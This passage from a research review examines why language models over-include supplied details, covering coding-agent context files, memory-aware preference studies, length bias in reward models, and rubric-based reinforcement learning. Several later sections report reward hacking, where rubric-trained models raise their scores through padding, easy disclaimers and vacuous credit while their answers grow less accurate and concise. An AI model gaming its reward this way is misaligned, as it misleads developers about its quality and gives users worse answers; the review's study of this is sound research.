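None of the differences from having no file was statistically significant. The developers' files beat the generated ones at the usual 0.05 level, but one such result among four comparisons is fairly weak evidence. The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, with a p-value below 0.00001, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

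When given the files, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the tools that the notes recommended. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Some of that gap exists because projects that mention uv are set up for it, but agents also used such tools more on the same tasks with the file than without it. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with a file, which could mean that the extra instructions made the tasks harder.

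Descriptions of how the code was organized were less useful. They didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps, and GPT-5.1 mini took longer to reach those files. It spent steps searching for the notes and rereading them, sometimes more than once, even though their full text was already in its prompt.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study, found a similar result with newer models. It tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, repeating each three times. The agents had no notes, had the full file in every prompt, or could look up notes on demand. Claude Code succeeded in 53%, 56% and 56% of runs respectively, and Codex in 59%, 57% and 53%. Neither set of differences was significant, but the study was so small that it had a 43% chance of missing even a 30-point effect. Gloaguen and colleagues' results are therefore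 much better evidence that the effect is small.

Khatri's analysis of why attempts failed is more useful. In one task, the agent built the required feature but introduced a bug. In another, it renewed a login token only after a request had failed, although the task called for renewing it beforehand. Project notes wouldn't have supplied the missing skill. When Khatri reran two of the tasks that agents had nearly solved, adding the notes didn't turn a failure into a success for either agent.

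Following the notes sometimes saved work. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without notes, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt and 1.7 times when it could look notes up, and the average attempt became about ten minutes shorter. Khatri noticed this only after the fact, and the comparison of test runs covers four tasks, so it may not hold elsewhere. According to Khatri, an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues also found that agents finished faster with these files, the opposite of Gloaguen and colleagues' result on cost. The content of the notes may partly explain the disagreement, since an agent that follows instructions will do more work if they include extra checks and less if they include warnings about slow ones.

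It is therefore hard to tell how much of the extra work is over-inclusion. If a developer writes "run the tests before finishing" and the agent runs them after fixing a typo in a comment, the run is probably wasteful, but the developer may have wanted it anyway. Both studies graded the code only by whether it passed tests, so following a project's style or running checks that found nothing didn't count. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to necessary instructions that the project's other documentation doesn't contain. This would leave fewer unnecessary lines for an agent that acts on every line.

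## Do people prefer answers that use more of what they supplied?

Memory benchmarks count an unneeded personal detail in an answer as an error, but that is their designers' judgment, and users might disagree. If users like to see their own details in an answer, some apparent over-inclusion is good service, and training on their preferences will produce more of it.

Most research on preferences can't answer this question because it doesn't separate using more of what the user supplied from being longer or more complete. In the creamy chicken recipe, a paragraph on the history of cream sauces would add length, cooking times would add information the cook needs, and jam would use another item the user supplied. All three additions make the recipe longer, so a rater's preference for the longer of two recipes doesn't by itself show which addition the rater liked.

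### People judging answers about themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, is the most direct test because it compares answers written with and without supplied facts about the user. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of questions they had recently asked, and they also entered things they had done in the past month. For each question, software retrieved nine of these memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered twice, once with the nine memories in the prompt and once without, and the participant chose the answer they would rather receive. After removing incomplete pairs and careless work, the researchers kept 821 judgments from 87 people.

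Three prompts instructed the models on how to use the memories. The conservative prompt allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. The ordinary prompt instructed the model to use memories where they were relevant, and the aggressive prompt instructed it to look for ways to connect every question to the user's life.

| Answers compared | Preferred with memories | Preferred without | About the same |
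|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative prompt | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary prompt | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive prompt | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

The more strongly the prompt called for personal detail, the less often people preferred the result. This trend is plausible, but the evidence for it is not very strong. If each prompt accounted for a third of the judgments, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 43.3% and 34.6% about 4% of the time. The true probability is probably higher, because each person gave about nine judgments and one person's judgments tend to be similar.

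People's preferences depended more on the model than on the prompt. Under the same ordinary instructions, they leaned towards the memory version from GPT-5.2 and Claude but clearly against the one from Gemini. Users therefore seem to object to how some models use personal details, rather than to the use of personal details in general.

One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. A retrieved memory mentioned the Tom Holland Spider-Man trilogy, so the model could suggest one film a night. Without memories, it had to ask what "them" meant. The answer with memories also mentioned the user's outdoor weekends and a past trip to the cinema, which the question didn't call for. The participant still slightly preferred that answer, perhaps because the one useful memory outweighed the rest.

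Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The version with memories scheduled the main block of work for noon, when the user was usually most productive, which looks like a sensible use of a stored fact. The participant rated the version without memories much better and gave no reason. That version had a more detailed schedule, so the preference may have had nothing to do with memory.

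A language model chose the 15 pairs of answers each participant saw, favouring pairs in which the memories had changed the answer most. In everyday use, memories will often make little difference, so ties are probably more common than in the table. The instructions also told participants that the answers differed in how they used memory, which may have made them look for personal details. The researchers did not count how many of the nine memories each answer used, so the study compares levels of encouragement to use memories rather than the number used.

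### Automatic judges like memories more than people do

Ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later. They preferred the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers therefore used only the 291 "much better" judgments to test whether automatic evaluators agree with people.

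The researchers tested a reward model from the open Skywork family and GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge. Each received the question, the memories and the answers. The researchers also ran the reward model without the memories.

| Who or what chose | Chose the memory version | Agreed with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 67.2% | 58.1% |
| Skywork reward model, shown the memories | 81.1% | 52.9% |
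| Skywork reward model, not shown the memories | 19.6% | 58.8% |
| Always choosing the version without memories | 0% | 55.0% |

Neither evaluator predicted people's choices much better than a rule that always rejects the memory version. Both strongly preferred the memory version when they could see the memories. Giving the judge explicit criteria barely helped. One prompt discouraged it from rewarding length or personal references for their own sake and told it to prefer answers that left a memory out over answers that forced it in, but its agreement with participants rose only to 59.6%.

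The reward model's reversal is the oddest result. The answers were the same in both runs, so a preference for personal detail can't explain it alone. An answer that mentions the user's productive hours probably scores as responsive when the prompt contains that fact, and as invented or off-topic when it doesn't. If so, the reward model treats a fact's presence in the prompt as a reason to use it. Earlier sections found the same error in models that write answers, which treat optional information as required.

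The 45.0% for participants depends partly on how many pairs came from each model. The paper's breakdown by model implies that people chose the memory version in 57 of 110 pairs from GPT-5.2, 40 of 136 from Gemini and 34 of 45 from Claude. Gemini, whose use of memory people liked least, supplied nearly half of the pairs. If each model had counted equally, people would have chosen the memory version about 52% of the time. That would still be well below the rates for the judge and the reward model, though those would shift too.

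### What people's choices depended on

The researchers then built their own predictor. A language model looked at pairs with people's choices attached and proposed reasons for them, which a second pass merged into twelve features. A logistic regression gave each feature a weight. The predicted probability that a person prefers the memory version is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

Most of the x values compare the two answers on one feature, such as the number of headings. The researchers rescaled each so that a change of 1 is one standard deviation, a typical difference between pairs. Each increase of 1 then multiplies the odds by e^w, where w is the weight. The last column below shows this multiplier.

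| Feature | Weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| More headings in the memory version | +0.646 | × 1.91 |
| Greater length of the memory version | +0.571 | × 1.77 |
| Relevance of the retrieved memories to the question | +0.386 | × 1.47 |
| Assumptions about the user that the memories justify | +0.323 | × 1.38 |
| A clear next action | +0.191 | × 1.21 |
| Unwarranted assumptions about the user | −0.201 | × 0.82 |
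| Breadth of information and alternatives covered | −0.083 | × 0.92 |

People favoured longer answers and more headings, the two features with the largest weights. They also favoured the memory version when the retrieved memories suited the question, and disliked answers that assumed more about them than the question established. The judge scored the memories' relevance before seeing either answer, so the weight on relevance reflects whether the right facts were available, not how many of them the model used.

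Breadth is the closest of the twelve features to completeness, and its weight is slightly negative. This suggests that, between two answers of equal length, people didn't prefer the one that covered more alternatives. It doesn't mean people dislike complete answers, because broader answers are usually longer, and the weight on length may include some of what people liked about breadth.

For people not in its training data, the predictor matched 72.8% of choices, close to the 74% rate at which people agreed with themselves. It matched 62.5% using only the memory features and 67.0% using only the others. Length, layout and general quality therefore predicted people's choices better than the memory features did, even in a study about memory.

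### How much do people like length?

Larger collections of preferences contain much more evidence about answer length, but little about the use of supplied items. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), helped make such collections central to training assistants. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, credit it with the now standard sequence of instruction tuning followed by RLHF.

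Oprea and Bâra analysed about 169,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic had released along with people's choices between them. The chosen answer was on average 16 characters, or about three words, longer than the rejected one, which they reasonably call a modest bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs in a test set from the same data.

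The preference can also reverse. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 29 professional annotators compare answers to Chinese prompts. The annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the two differed moderately in length and the shorter one when the gap was very large, though Wen and colleagues note that these tendencies were not very pronounced. In the two test sets, the chosen answers were on average about 17 and 9 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

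The annotators' guidelines may have contributed to this, because they listed avoiding "excessive or redundant information" as part of being helpful. But instructions alone don't remove the bias. Wen and colleagues also told GPT-4o not to let length affect its choices when it labelled a larger set of answers, yet the answers it chose were on average 64 characters longer than those it rejected. In a smaller training set that people labelled, the difference was 7 characters.

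None of these figures separates padding from useful content. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) comes closer to measuring what raters care about. One group of crowdworkers marked answers for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the same answers overall from 1 to 5. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less.

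A refusal is the most extreme omission, since it leaves out everything the user wanted. The result so far fits the idea that raters punish omissions more than excess, but doesn't test it. None of the ten error categories covers leaving out one required item. The category for irrelevant information also includes answers that go off topic, so it doesn't show how much raters mind a single unnecessary ingredient. One task, writing a product description from a title and a specification, was similar to writing a recipe from a list, but Hosking and colleagues didn't measure how much of each specification the descriptions used.

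The researchers also found that raters judge some errors by general impression. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, raters marked it as less factual, although being irrelevant doesn't make its statements false. Raters also missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They might likewise overlook a poor choice of ingredient, such as strawberry jam with chicken, if the recipe confidently explains why it belongs.

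### Reward models exaggerate the preference

A weak human preference for longer answers can become a strong one in a reward model. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of human choices between answers to general questions, 59.6% of preferences drawn from upvotes on technical questions, and 63.1% of artificial preferences between chat replies. When the researchers used reward models trained on these three sets to score eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

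Reinforcement learning then made the language model's answers longer, from an average of 100 tokens to 230 on the general questions. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each band. Higher scores at a similar length accounted for only 2% of the gain on general questions, compared with 27% for chat and 53% for technical questions.

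They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked at nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 156 scores 1. Simulated raters preferred the model trained with this formula to the original in 56% of comparisons on general questions, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. On the other two sets, the model trained with the formula did one percentage point better than the one trained with the learned reward. The raters were OpenAI models, not people, and may have favored longer answers.

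But length alone can't explain these simulated raters' preferences. Singhal and colleagues had the original model write eight answers to each general question and kept the longest. Those answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though they were longer than those from the model trained on the formula. Training for length seems to have also made the answers more descriptive, and the raters may have been rewarding that.

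In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate such features. They had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one trait, such as wordiness, list formatting or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

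The automatic evaluators disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. They preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, but reward models disagreed with people least on this trait because people liked structure too. This is consistent with the large weight on headings in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The rewriting for wordiness made answers longer without adding much information, and evaluators chose the longer version 60.1% of the time.

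Vagueness is the trait most relevant to over-inclusion. A specific answer about exercise explains that it reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. A vague one states that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague answer mentions more points but explains none of them. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs comparing specific and vague answers, which is worse than chance. Vagueness is only partly comparable to over-inclusion, because the points in a vague answer come from the model and not from the user.

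The training data seem partly responsible. In a sample of the pairs used to train the four reward models, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer showed the unwanted trait. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people fairly well and the new pairs overcorrected them. A developer could make similar pairs in which the rejected recipe contains an unnecessary ingredient.

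### But longer answers are often better

People may have a good reason to favour longer answers. A recipe with cooking times, for example, is longer and more useful than one without them. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may reflect how informative an answer is. If so, a reward model that scores longer answers higher is partly rewarding completeness, and suppressing that tendency could make answers worse.

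In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that penalizing length can make a model less accurate on some questions and raise its stated confidence. They trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model, the same version as in the memory study, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on factual questions that the model had to answer in its own words fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

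Lamparth and colleagues argue that a reward model scores answers on several traits at once, so a penalty on one pushes the language model towards the others. Expressions of doubt are easy to cut because they take up words and sound less confident. A length penalty makes answers shorter but doesn't teach the model which parts to leave out, so a model shortening its recipe might likewise drop the cooking times and keep the jam.

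Shorter answers don't have to be worse, though. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced their technical questions so that, at every difference in length, the longer answer was preferred half the time. A model trained on the rebalanced data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated raters preferred them 57% of the time. The same rebalancing made chat replies worse. Zhao and colleagues found that reward models' scores rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token doesn't account for this pattern and can lower a short answer's score for adding something useful.

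The reply defends completeness better than it defends over-inclusion. It explains why a user would want cooking times, and perhaps why a user might accept a few unnecessary details in an otherwise thorough answer, but not why anyone would want the gherkins. In the memory study, people liked longer answers but still liked the answers less when the prompt pushed for more personal detail.

### From raters to the twelve-ingredient dinner

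The usual explanation for over-inclusion is that raters prefer answers that use more of the supplied items, a reward model learns this preference from their choices, and the language model then learns to use everything. Researchers have measured each of these steps for answer length, but not for the use of supplied items.

| Step | Length | Use of supplied items |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer more of it | Measured: a weak preference that can reverse when the gap is large | Measured for memories: no general preference, and less liking when prompts pushed harder |
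| Reward models prefer it more than people do | Measured | Measured for one reward model, and only when it could see the memories |
| The preference data cause this | Measured: changing the data changes the reward model | Inferred |
| Training with the reward model produces more of it | Measured in small models | Inferred |

The explanation's first step, that people prefer answers that use more of what they supplied, is the weakest. In the one study that bears on it directly, people didn't generally prefer answers that drew on more of what the model knew about them. But the explanation could hold without that step. If a developer trains an assistant with a reward model that picks the answer with memories 81.1% of the time, the assistant may learn to use memories more than its users want. The reward models behind ChatGPT and Claude are private, so it's unclear whether they have the same bias.

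It is also unclear how well a reward model's choices between finished answers predict what training with it will produce. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another trait. After training, the language model writes new answers, which may exploit weaknesses that the fixed set did not reveal. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a score of this kind, 72.8% accuracy, and describes training an assistant with its predictor as the next step.

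Ordinary raters may also differ from the people in the memory study, who judged answers to their own questions. Someone rating a stranger's dinner recipe can quickly check whether it uses all twelve ingredients, but can't taste the sauce and may not know what the stranger wanted. Hosking and colleagues note that annotators look for shortcuts and tend to rely on whatever is easy to see. Such a rater might reward the twelve-ingredient dinner even though the user would prefer the creamy chicken. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by having the user and a stranger rate the same pairs of recipes, with length and cooking instructions kept equal.

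The same comparison could test the insurance explanation. Raters would choose between a dinner that leaves out the required spinach and one that includes it along with unwanted items such as jam. Researchers would vary the number of unwanted items to find how many raters accept before they prefer the dinner without spinach. If raters rarely switched to that dinner, training a model on their choices would favor including everything.

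## Can rewards for covering every point teach a model to include too much?

A model trained on rubrics earns credit for each point its answers cover. Rubrics let developers see what they are rewarding, which is hard with an ordinary reward model, but they also reward the model for covering as many points as possible. If some of those points are optional, training could produce answers like the twelve-ingredient dinner even if raters never preferred them.

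### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model first writes a rubric for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The model in training then writes 16 answers to the prompt, and an LLM judge marks every criterion as met (1) or not met (0). If criterion j has weight wⱼ and mark cⱼ, the answer's reward is

reward = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

An answer that meets criteria worth 3 of 5 available points scores 0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average of the 16 answers.

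The experiments used weights of 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Meeting an optional criterion therefore always raises the reward, though by less than meeting an essential one.

The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using rubrics and another using a judge's plain score from 1 to 10. The rubric version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. These gains came from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, instead of adding up separate marks.

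Removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls may not have matched the model's actual mistakes. HealthBench may also be a poor test of pitfalls, since about three quarters of its scoring weight is on things an answer should contain.

One of the published training rubrics gives credit for repeating facts that the user supplied. The user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man who weighs 65 kg, and lists his blood pH, carbon dioxide, bicarbonate and base deficit (a measure of how much base the blood lacks). The reference answer calculates the full dose from the base deficit and weight alone, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, and recommends starting with about 150. Yet one criterion, worth 13% of the reward under the scoring weights above, requires the answer to work in the weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate.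 Mentioning the pH makes sense because it shows how serious the case is, but a good answer could leave out the carbon dioxide. The rubric's only pitfall is failing to mention a risk, so the rubric doesn't penalize including too much.

### Checklists taken from the user's request

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) bases its checklists on the user's request instead of a reference answer. For 130,000 real requests to chatbots, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways such answers could fail. The larger model phrased these as yes-or-no questions and gave each a weight from 0 to 100.

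The model in training then wrote two answers to each request. The larger model gave both answers a score from 0 to 100 on every question, repeating this 25 times to get a stable average. When a program could check a requirement, such as a keyword, the program's result also counted. The researchers calculated a weighted average of each answer's scores and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. They then trained the model directly on these pairs to favour the better answer.

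After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint in a FollowBench request 75.3% of the time, up from 71.4%. Its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1% on InfoBench, and from 51.3% to 54.6% on Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers to general requests with GPT-4's. This was the only automatic training signal in the comparison that improved the model on all five benchmarks.

The largest gain on FollowBench was on constraints about content, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. The researchers think checklists encourage a model to attend to the whole instruction. This helps when everything in the instruction is a requirement. But they define a checklist so that an answer must pass every item to be acceptable, which leaves no room for optional items.

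### Six criteria, two of which a good dinner would skip

Suppose a language model turns part of the fridge list into a rubric that gives an answer one point each for mentioning chicken, spinach, mushrooms, cream, strawberry jam and gherkins. A good dinner would leave out the jam and gherkins, so it would get 4 of 6 points, while a dinner with all six ingredients would get full marks. Each mention adds a point even if the ingredient makes the dinner worse, so the highest-scoring answer always mentions everything. In the decision rule described earlier, this means the penalty for including an unneeded item is zero.

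The rubric writer could take off two points for each unsuitable ingredient, or add a general criterion, "contains nothing unnecessary", worth one or three points. The table shows the total points under each rule.

| Dinner | No penalty | Two points off per unsuitable item | General criterion worth 1 | General criterion worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, spinach, mushrooms and cream | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
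| The same with jam | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| The same with jam and gherkins | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Penalizing each unnecessary item works as long as the penalty is larger than the point the item earns. But a rubric writer who knows that mentioning jam deserves a penalty could delete "mentions jam" from the rubric instead.

The general criterion doesn't require the writer to know which items are unsuitable, but it has to be worth more than all the unneeded mentions combined, which total 2 points here. Even if it is worth 3, an answer that includes the jam has already lost those points, so adding the gherkins raises its total from 5 to 6.

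### What training on rubrics did to the answers

Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a model's score without making its answers better. Shan and Shao (2026) compare it to overfitting in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A rubric is one estimate of what a good answer needs, and a model can fit that estimate too closely.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looked for this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. For each subject, the researchers trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no role in training, checked the answers. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

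The panel let the researchers separate judging errors from gaps in the rubric. A judge makes an error when it gives credit for something the answer doesn't contain. A rubric has a gap when it leaves out something that matters, such as keeping to the point, so even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answer.

The weak judge made more errors as medical training went on. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors included accepting half of a two-part requirement and crediting a point that the answer only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar error, vacuous credit, in which a judge gives a high mark for empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing.

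A stronger judge didn't close the gaps in the rubrics. When panel members saw the rubric, they preferred the answer from the model given medical training with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. A table in the paper that excludes ties implies about 86% and 82%.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
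| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The model improved most on criteria that were easy to meet, such as those calling for a safety disclaimer, since advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. It met 60% of the disclaimer criteria, up from 26%. Criteria calling for a specific factual statement are harder because the fact has to be right, and the model met only 34% of them, up from 21%.

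The preference for the original model depends partly on the panel's instructions to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it probably hurt the trained model. No people compared the answers, and the researchers ran each training setup only once. They also acknowledge that their evidence for the rubric's role is correlational.

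On HealthBench questions, the trained model's losses were smaller, at 1.38 points for conciseness and 0.24 overall. Its answers to these questions also grew less, from about 2,100 characters to 3,400, which seems a likelier reason than the one the researchers give, HealthBench's more balanced criteria. Those criteria can't explain the smaller losses, because the model hadn't trained on them and the panel didn't see them when giving these ratings.

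### Is adding up the marks to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline but explains it differently. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score, based on doctors' criteria that were not part of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

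The researchers blame the practice of adding up marks, because a model can make up for a missed decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. Before any training, they tested this by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test hardly changed it.

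They then trained the model with several other versions of the reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate marks added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups that count only when the answer meets every one | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
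| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The tighter limit made answers 42% shorter but barely more appropriate, so length by itself wasn't the main problem. Grouping the same criteria, which changes how the marks combine, recovered about a third of the loss. Even the best version stayed far below the untrained model, and its answers were still about three times as long.

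For the fridge question, grouping chicken, spinach and cooking times would prevent a model from making up for missing spinach by mentioning jam. But if the group also included "mentions jam", a model that left out this unwanted ingredient would lose credit for all four items.

Adding up marks doesn't always make answers worse. In writing tasks, the same kind of reward raised appropriateness by 16 points. The researchers can't fully explain this, but suggest models may blend new material into the writing instead of adding it at the end.

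### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

The usual rubric reward measures recall, the share of wanted points that an answer covers. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) add a measure of precision, the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct. They call the combined reward FORK.

A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings. For each criterion, the judge picks out the units that help meet it, and those units share one credit equally. If three sentences all give the cooking time, each gets a third of a credit. A sentence that mentions both the chicken and the spinach gets two credits if no other sentence mentions either. The judge then sets a threshold, and any unit below it counts as unnecessary.

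The judge also decides whether each unit is factually correct. Let Nᵢ be 1 if unit i is necessary and 0 if it isn't, and let Cᵢ do the same for correctness. For an answer with n units,

precision P = (1/n) Σᵢ NᵢCᵢ

The reward combines P with recall R:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight, and a β below 1 gives precision more weight.

Suppose the rubric now lists only chicken, spinach, mushrooms and cream, with equal weights, and an answer has one correct sentence about each ingredient it uses. Adding jam and gherkins leaves R at 1, but only four of the six sentences are necessary, so P falls to 0.67. With β = 1, the reward is 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.80.

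| Dinner | Recall | Precision | Reward with β = 1 | Reward with β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four listed ingredients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The four with jam and gherkins | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Three of the four | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Recall alone would give the first two dinners the same score, so it would not reward the model for leaving out the jam. β also determines which mistake lowers the score more. A dinner missing one wanted ingredient scores higher than a dinner with two unwanted ones when β = 1, but slightly lower when β = 1.25.

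However, precision can't correct a bad rubric. If the criteria include "mentions jam" and "mentions gherkins", the sentences about them earn credit and count as necessary, so the six-ingredient dinner gets a perfect score again.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with FORK and several other rewards. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers and compared them with the original model's.

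| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the original | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage alone | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with heavier negative criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
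| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK with β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

According to the abstract, FORK raised the figure from 10.6% to 68.0%. The 10.6% is for the method that adds criteria during training, and the figure with coverage alone was only 3.1%. Answers from the coverage-only model were probably close to the limit of 2,000 tokens. In one example, when a user asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and then answered again in more detail, more than once.

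FORK with β = 1 scored about three points lower on coverage than the coverage-only reward. With β = 1.25, coverage was 35.8, about the same as with the coverage-only reward, and precision was still 49.0. On science questions, FORK with β = 1.25 raised the share of answers preferred to the original model's from 38.6% to 61.5%.

Training on a judge's overall preference did nearly as well on medical questions, so a developer doesn't need the precision formula to avoid very long answers. FORK's advantage is that it keeps more of the wanted content. The comparison used the earlier panel's instructions, which emphasized accuracy and conciseness, so people might have judged some of the answers differently.

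### Why one penalty may not be enough

Adding negative criteria alone did little in Ryu and colleagues' medical test. Two general criteria, that every part of an answer should be necessary and every claim correct, raised precision only from 25.5 to 27.6. As in the six-ingredient example, extra material may have earned more points than a single general criterion took away.

Giving more weight to existing negative criteria didn't help either, perhaps because many of them are too specific. One criterion in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* penalizes inventing eligibility rules, so it wouldn't discourage a long answer full of accurate but unnecessary advice.

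Results from checklist training are more encouraging. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added a criterion against excessive or off-topic information to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight of 100. The final model improved from 42.8% to 48.4% even on the version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for style, so the gains don't seem to come just from longer or more heavily formatted answers. It is unclear how much the extra criterion contributed. The training also used a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model probably had less chance to learn that ever longer answers score well.

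*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, so that a model is less able to learn what the judge scores highly. This wouldn't fix the rubric with six ingredients, because an answer that mentioned everything would still get full marks whichever criteria remained.

A reward could instead treat required and optional points differently. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) counts them separately when it scores coverage, so a reward could credit optional points only when the required ones are present. FTF-RL, described earlier, rewards a model for correctly sorting must-haves from nice-to-haves. Under either approach, leaving out an optional item scores no better than including it unless the reward also measures the quality of the whole answer.

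### From a rubric writer's points to a user's list

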